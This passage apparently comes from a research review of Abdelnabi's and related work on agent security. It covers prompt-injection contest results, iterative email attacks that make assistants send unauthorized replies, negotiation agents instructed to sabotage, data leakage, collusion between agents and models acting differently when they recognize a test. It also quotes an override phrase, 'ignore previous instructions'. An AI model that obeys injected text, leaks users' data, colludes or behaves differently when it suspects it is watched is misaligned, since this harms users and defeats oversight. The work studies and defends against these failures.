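For the second phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody beat the combined defenses on GPT-4o-mini. However, this phase used only the two simpler scenarios, and too much changed at once to credit the result to any single improvement.

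The laboratory scores would have led an operator to expect far fewer missed attacks than the contest revealed. After the first phase, the organizers reran the detectors on 25,323 submissions that had triggered the email tool, with the alarm threshold set high enough to produce no false alarms on a set of harmless synthetic emails. The probe on Phi-3, which had a ROC AUC of 0.996 in the laboratory, caught 76.1% of these attacks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because ROC AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, while a product has to use one, usually a strict one because most emails are harmless.

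TaskTracker probes on newer models still outperformed text classifiers, catching 88.1% and 94.9% of the same attacks, while two versions of Microsoft's classifier caught 60.4% and 67.8%. But the LLM judge, which also reads the text, caught 99.4%. The 2024 paper had compared the probe only with smaller classifiers, so their weaker results may have been partly due to those particular classifiers rather than to reading text in general. On the attacks from the second phase, the newer probes caught 99.1% and 99.8%, slightly more than the judge's 96.5%. They also cost much less to run than a second LLM.

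### How exposed newer models are

The organizers later replayed contest attacks, without adapting them, on models that had not taken part. GPT-4o sent the unauthorized email in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47% and GPT-5 in 22.8%. On older benchmarks of AI agents, which rely on a small number of attack templates, attacks had succeeded against GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the organizers had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the strategies that had worked in the contest. Of these, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2, with no attempt to improve the ones that failed.

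Rates also differ widely between developers. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a malicious web page could make an agent leak a company secret. Each attack had one try, and the model had only its built-in protection. Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of the tests, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in 6.0%. Model size didn't explain the differences, since the largest Qwen3 model tested failed more than three times as often as a much smaller one.

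Tests with fixed attacks understate what a persistent attacker can do. In May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 whose user had asked only for read-only help, such as a summary. Ordinary emails claiming that the assistant had permission to reply got it to send something in under 1% of 150 scenarios. The researchers then had another copy of the model rewrite the emails, with feedback, for up to 15 rounds in each of three runs, and the success rate rose to 96.7%. Without further changes, the best of these emails also worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

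The attacking model had the assistant's standing instructions, which a real attacker might not. The test also counted any unauthorized email as a success, even a polite acknowledgment, so it doesn't show that the assistants would hand over secrets as readily. The percentages date from the spring of 2026, and newer models have come out since.

Specialized defenses did poorly on emails that claimed false authority. Two versions of Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59, close to chance, at distinguishing these emails from nearly identical ones without false claims. Both looked only at the email, but the answer depended on what the user had authorized. Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection, sent unauthorized replies to 88.2% of the emails claiming authority, compared with 54.0% for ordinary Llama 3.3.

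A clear rule from the user helped when there was no attacker. In another experiment, a colleague's message asked the assistant to do a permitted task and also to write to someone outside the organization, which was not permitted. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside communication needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

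## Simulations of agents that negotiate, share data and collude

The attacks on email assistants all depended on someone trying to turn the assistant against its user. When two people's assistants deal with each other, a user can lose out without an attacker, because the other person's assistant bargains harder or their own reveals too much. Abdelnabi began studying such exchanges in simulations in 2023, the same year as the paper on indirect prompt injection.

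### A negotiation with secret scores

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) turned a role-playing exercise for teaching negotiation into a test for LLMs. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. In the exercise, called a scorable negotiation, each party has a numerical score for every option, so a program can measure the outcome.

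In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a sports zone on the coast at Aberdeen, Scotland. It negotiates with a ministry, the governor, a workers' union, an environmental group and the neighboring cities. The six parties have to settle five issues: the size of the government grant, the location of the buildings, environmental protection, compensation for the other cities and hiring rules. Each issue has three to five options, for a total of 720 possible deals.

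Each agent knows only its own scores, which add up to at most 100, and its own threshold, the lowest total it should accept. In an invented example, a deal is worth 30, 10, 20, 0 and 5 points to the union on the five issues. The total is 65 and the union's threshold is 55, so the union should accept. If the same deal is worth 50 points to the governor, whose threshold is 60, the governor should refuse. A deal is valid if it satisfies at least five parties, including the company and the ministry, which pays the grant and holds a veto. The deal can therefore still pass if the governor refuses, but not if the ministry does. In the standard game, 55 deals are valid and 12 of those satisfy everyone.

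The company's agent opens with its ideal deal. The agents then take 24 turns in random order. On each turn, an agent sees the last six public messages, writes private notes, and then supports an earlier deal or proposes a new one. At the end, the company's agent makes a final proposal, which the program checks against the secret thresholds without a vote by the agents.

Abdelnabi and colleagues describe an agent's incentives by how much weight it gives to each party's score. Agent *i* looks for a deal *π* above its own threshold that maximizes

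$$f(\pi) = w_i S_i(\pi) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j S_j^{*}(\pi)$$

where *S<sub>i</sub>* is its own score and *S<sub>j</sub>*\* is its guess at another party's score. A compromising agent gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's, and a greedy one gives it far more. An adversary also gives its victim's score a negative weight. The agents never compute this formula. The researchers put the incentives into words, such as an instruction to accommodate the other parties.

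The table gives the share of games that ended in a valid deal. The models are now several generations old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

| Setting | Valid final deal (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 in all roles, standard game | 81 |
| GPT-3.5 in all roles, standard game | 20 |
| GPT-4, only 17 valid deals | 30 |
| GPT-4, greedy company | 27 |
| GPT-4, adversary with a chosen victim | 58 |
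| GPT-3.5 as the company, GPT-4 in other roles | 50 |
| GPT-3.5 as the parties that benefit from the project, GPT-4 in other roles | 62 |

The paper gives 20 games per setting. (The true number must have varied a little, since 81% is impossible with exactly 20 games, while 17 out of 21 would fit.) With so few games, the 95% margin of error on GPT-4's main result is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{20}} \approx 0.17$$

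or 17 percentage points either way. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is far too large to be chance, as are the drops with a greedy company or only 17 valid deals. The drop from 81% to 58% with an adversary could be chance. The two settings also have different rules, because a deal in the adversarial game has to satisfy all five of the other parties, while the standard game allows one of four parties to be left out.

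The prompt mattered as much as the model. When the prompt asked GPT-4 to work through every reasoning step the researchers had devised, it tended to pick whichever deal scored highest for itself and succeeded in only 15% of games. Its success rate rose to 81% after they removed the steps of scoring the earlier deals and listing three candidate deals. The researchers chose this shorter prompt because it worked best for GPT-4 on this game, so the 81% somewhat overstates its performance, but GPT-4 also succeeded 65% to 86% of the time on three new games.

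### Weaker assistants and instructed malice

In the mixed groups, GPT-3.5 agents sometimes got worse terms than GPT-4 agents had got in the same roles, so a person with a weaker assistant might be at an unfair disadvantage in a negotiation. However, the GPT-3.5 agents often miscalculated and proposed deals below their own thresholds, so they were not simply outwitted. When the company's agent did this at the end, the negotiation failed for everyone, including the parties with the better model. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a broader concern about unreliable assistants than for the idea that strong assistants exploit weak ones. A fairer test of exploitation would use two models that both calculate correctly but differ in bargaining skill.

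Greedy agents sometimes won concessions that hurt the whole group. In one game, the other parties gave in to a greedy agent's environmental demands. The company's agent then calculated that its final proposal was worth 49 points, below its threshold of 55, and made the proposal anyway.

The researchers told the adversarial agent to isolate one party by pushing for deals that party would oppose, and promised it a higher score if the talks collapsed. GPT-4 turned this general instruction into specific harmful proposals without seeing the targeted party's scores, and that party ended up with a lower score. GPT-3.5 could not do the same. These results show that GPT-4 could sabotage a negotiation when instructed to, but not that it would do so when negotiating for a user who had asked for a good deal.

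*MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models in similar negotiations, using 200 tasks in which three to seven agents have to reach agreement while protecting private facts that affect the solution. Even when explicitly told not to reveal those facts, GPT-5 leaked 25.0% of them, Claude Opus 4.1 leaked 31.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 50.7%. GPT-4 leaked 56.0%, although it had never revealed a score in Abdelnabi's games.

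Abdelnabi's team looked for any mention of a score or threshold, which an agent can easily leave out, while Juneja and colleagues also counted hints that gave away part of a secret. Their rate for complete disclosures alone was much lower, at 5.0% for GPT-5 and 8.0% for GPT-4.

### Firewalls between assistants

A developer who can't rely on instructions to keep a secret can limit what the assistant reads. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) tested this on an assistant that plans a trip with a travel company's agent. The assistant can look up its user's calendar, emails, purchases and medical records. The company may need to know about a dietary restriction to book a restaurant, but it doesn't need to know the diagnosis behind it. In keeping with contextual integrity, the task determines what the assistant may share and in how much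 detail.

The first version had three firewalls, and a later revision has two, one of which handles incoming messages. An LLM translates each message into a form with fixed fields, such as dates and prices, and a conventional program rejects any field or value that the form doesn't allow. The program also replaces names with labels, so a hotel called "ignore previous instructions" reaches the assistant as "hotel_3".

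The other firewall filters the user's data before it reaches the assistant. It may replace an exact age with "adult", or give a budget as a range and withhold the spending history. This firewall never receives the travel company's messages, so the company can't use them to make it release more.

An LLM writes the rules for both firewalls in advance from sample conversations. It bases the message form only on harmless conversations, because attacks might add fields that no honest company needs. To write the data rules, it compares harmless conversations with attacks to identify the limits of appropriate sharing.

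With GPT-5 in every role, using both firewalls cut the success rate of attempts to extract private information from 88.5% to 7.8%. The success rate of security attacks, such as pushing a more expensive hotel or tampering with the calendar, fell from 55.3% to 3.3%. The assistant still achieved about 96% of its planning goals. Results were somewhat weaker when Abdelnabi and colleagues included insurance and real estate. Across the three domains, the success rate of privacy attacks against Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 72.9% to 16.8%.

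Each firewall also helped on its own. Filtering the data cut the success rate of privacy attacks on GPT-5 to 29.3%, and translating the messages cut it to 20.7%. With translation alone, the assistant still had all of the user's data, but it shared less once the travel company could no longer use persuasive language.

The fixed form blocks hidden commands however they are worded, but people could still enter dishonest values, such as a seller giving a misleading price. The approach also suits trip planning better than open-ended requests, for which nobody can list the necessary fields beforehand. Some of the conversations used to develop the rules came from the same benchmark as the test and involved two of its four user profiles, although Abdelnabi and colleagues report that the rules also protected the other two.

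A model can also be taught through training what is proper to share. Abdelnabi co-wrote a paper on this approach, *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with Guangchen Lan and others.

### Measuring collusion

The firewalls protect an assistant from an outsider, but in a team of agents with a common goal, the harm may come from other members. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Abdelnabi, introduces a testbed for such teams. The agents write to shared message boards, which researchers can monitor or tamper with, and a numerical objective scores the group's result.

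In one task, ten agents running on GPT-4.1-mini scheduled meetings. An attacker extracted private details with complete accuracy, and another attack overloaded the agents' context windows in every run. Attacks on the group's decisions had little effect. According to the paper, one adversarial agent is enough to "misalign the entire system", yet the group's average score was 81.7 with such an agent and 81.8 without one. Repeatedly planting false messages lowered the score to 79.1, still a small change given how much scores varied between runs.

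An agent that leaks a secret to another agent in a test like this might also reveal it to a person, so the leak may have little to do with the interaction between agents. In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that a failure among several agents doesn't prove that their interaction caused it. This is less of a problem for studies of collusion, because collusion requires a relationship between agents.

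Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, used the testbed to study collusion, which they define as coordination by some agents toward a goal that harms the objective given to the whole group. They measure the harm as regret:

$$\text{regret} = F(x^{*}) - F(\tilde{x})$$

Here *F* is the group's score, *x*\* is the set of choices the agents make in normal operation, and *x̃* is the set they make when some may be colluding. If a team normally scores 100 and now scores 90, its regret is 10.

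A team can also score badly because of honest mistakes, so the researchers check who bears the loss. They calculate how much each agent could have gained by changing only its own choice, then subtract the average for the suspected colluders from the average for the others. A positive result, which they call a coalition advantage, means that the suspected colluders had less to gain, on average, than the rest of the team.

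In the main test, which covered nineteen models, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. An LLM judge rated the agents' messages from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (clear and central collusion). The private channel raised the rating by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval was −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could easily be zero.

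The coalition advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models. If each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 11 would rise about one time in three. The abstract's statement that most models show a propensity to collude is therefore too strong for their behavior. In a follow-up with 50 runs per condition, GPT-4.1-mini did gain a significant advantage, but the researchers had picked that model because its first result was high.

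The evidence from the messages is also ambiguous. In one example of what the paper calls unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work, which is good teamwork. On the simplest of the judge's three scales, a rating of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more room to talk.

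Instructions to collude had a clearer effect. When the researchers told the pair to maximize their joint reward, the coalition advantage rose for 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's rating also rose by at least one point for 15. Even then, the agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Agents may plan to collude but coordinate badly, or find that no available action helps them. In a task about dividing up software work, agents running on Kimi K2 gained little even when they chose first, because they overlooked better options. Agents can also coordinate successfully through brief messages that look harmless to the judge.

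An agent's role also affects what it can achieve. In a simulated hospital network, colluding agents told to sabotage the group did damage more reliably when one of them controlled the shared supplies. Monitoring only the agents' messages would miss this difference, and monitoring only results could mistake an unlucky team for a dishonest one.

### When a model recognizes a test

Nakamura and colleagues did not measure whether their agents recognized the simulation as a test. This is worth checking because Abdelnabi and Salem had earlier altered such recognition inside three open models and observed changes in the models' behavior, as reported in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025). They use "awareness" loosely to mean signs of it in a model's output or activations, and make no claim about consciousness.

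The researchers wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair mentioned a plausible website and the other an obviously fictional one. An LLM judge marked passages in the models' written reasoning that mentioned a possible test. The researchers then trained a linear probe that distinguished the activations for these passages from those for ordinary reasoning with 93% to 95% accuracy. They edited the models' weights to strengthen or weaken the pattern the probe had found. In QwQ, one of the models, signs of test awareness appeared in 17.7% of responses before the edit, 57.9% after strengthening and 0.8% after weakening.

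To measure compliance, they used 150 pairs of harmful tasks that required a tool, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University". The table shows how often, in percent, each model carried out the task when the institution was real.

| Model | Awareness weakened | Unmodified | Awareness strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 28.8 | 36.2 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3 | 41.8 | 20.1 | 22.2 |
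| Distill-Qwen | 9.4 | 12.0 | 27.5 |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied more often when test awareness was stronger, perhaps because a test seemed to have no real consequences. Qwen3 complied twice as often when awareness was weaker, perhaps because the possibility of a test had made it more cautious. All three unmodified models complied more often when the institution was fictional. QwQ, for example, complied 69.7% of the time in that case.

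The edits probably changed more than one thing, since they also affected how often the models described a request as hypothetical. Abdelnabi and Salem note that the two ideas often appear in the same sentence. On two other sets of harmful requests, which asked for text instead of a tool call, an LLM judge found no significant change in compliance.

The negotiation games and the collusion tests are full of invented companies and colleagues, which a model could take as signs that it is being tested. If the model reacted like QwQ, a simulation would overstate how likely it is to do harm in real use, and if it reacted like Qwen3, the simulation would understate this. Abdelnabi and Salem tested single requests, not groups of agents, so their percentages can't be used to correct a simulation's results.
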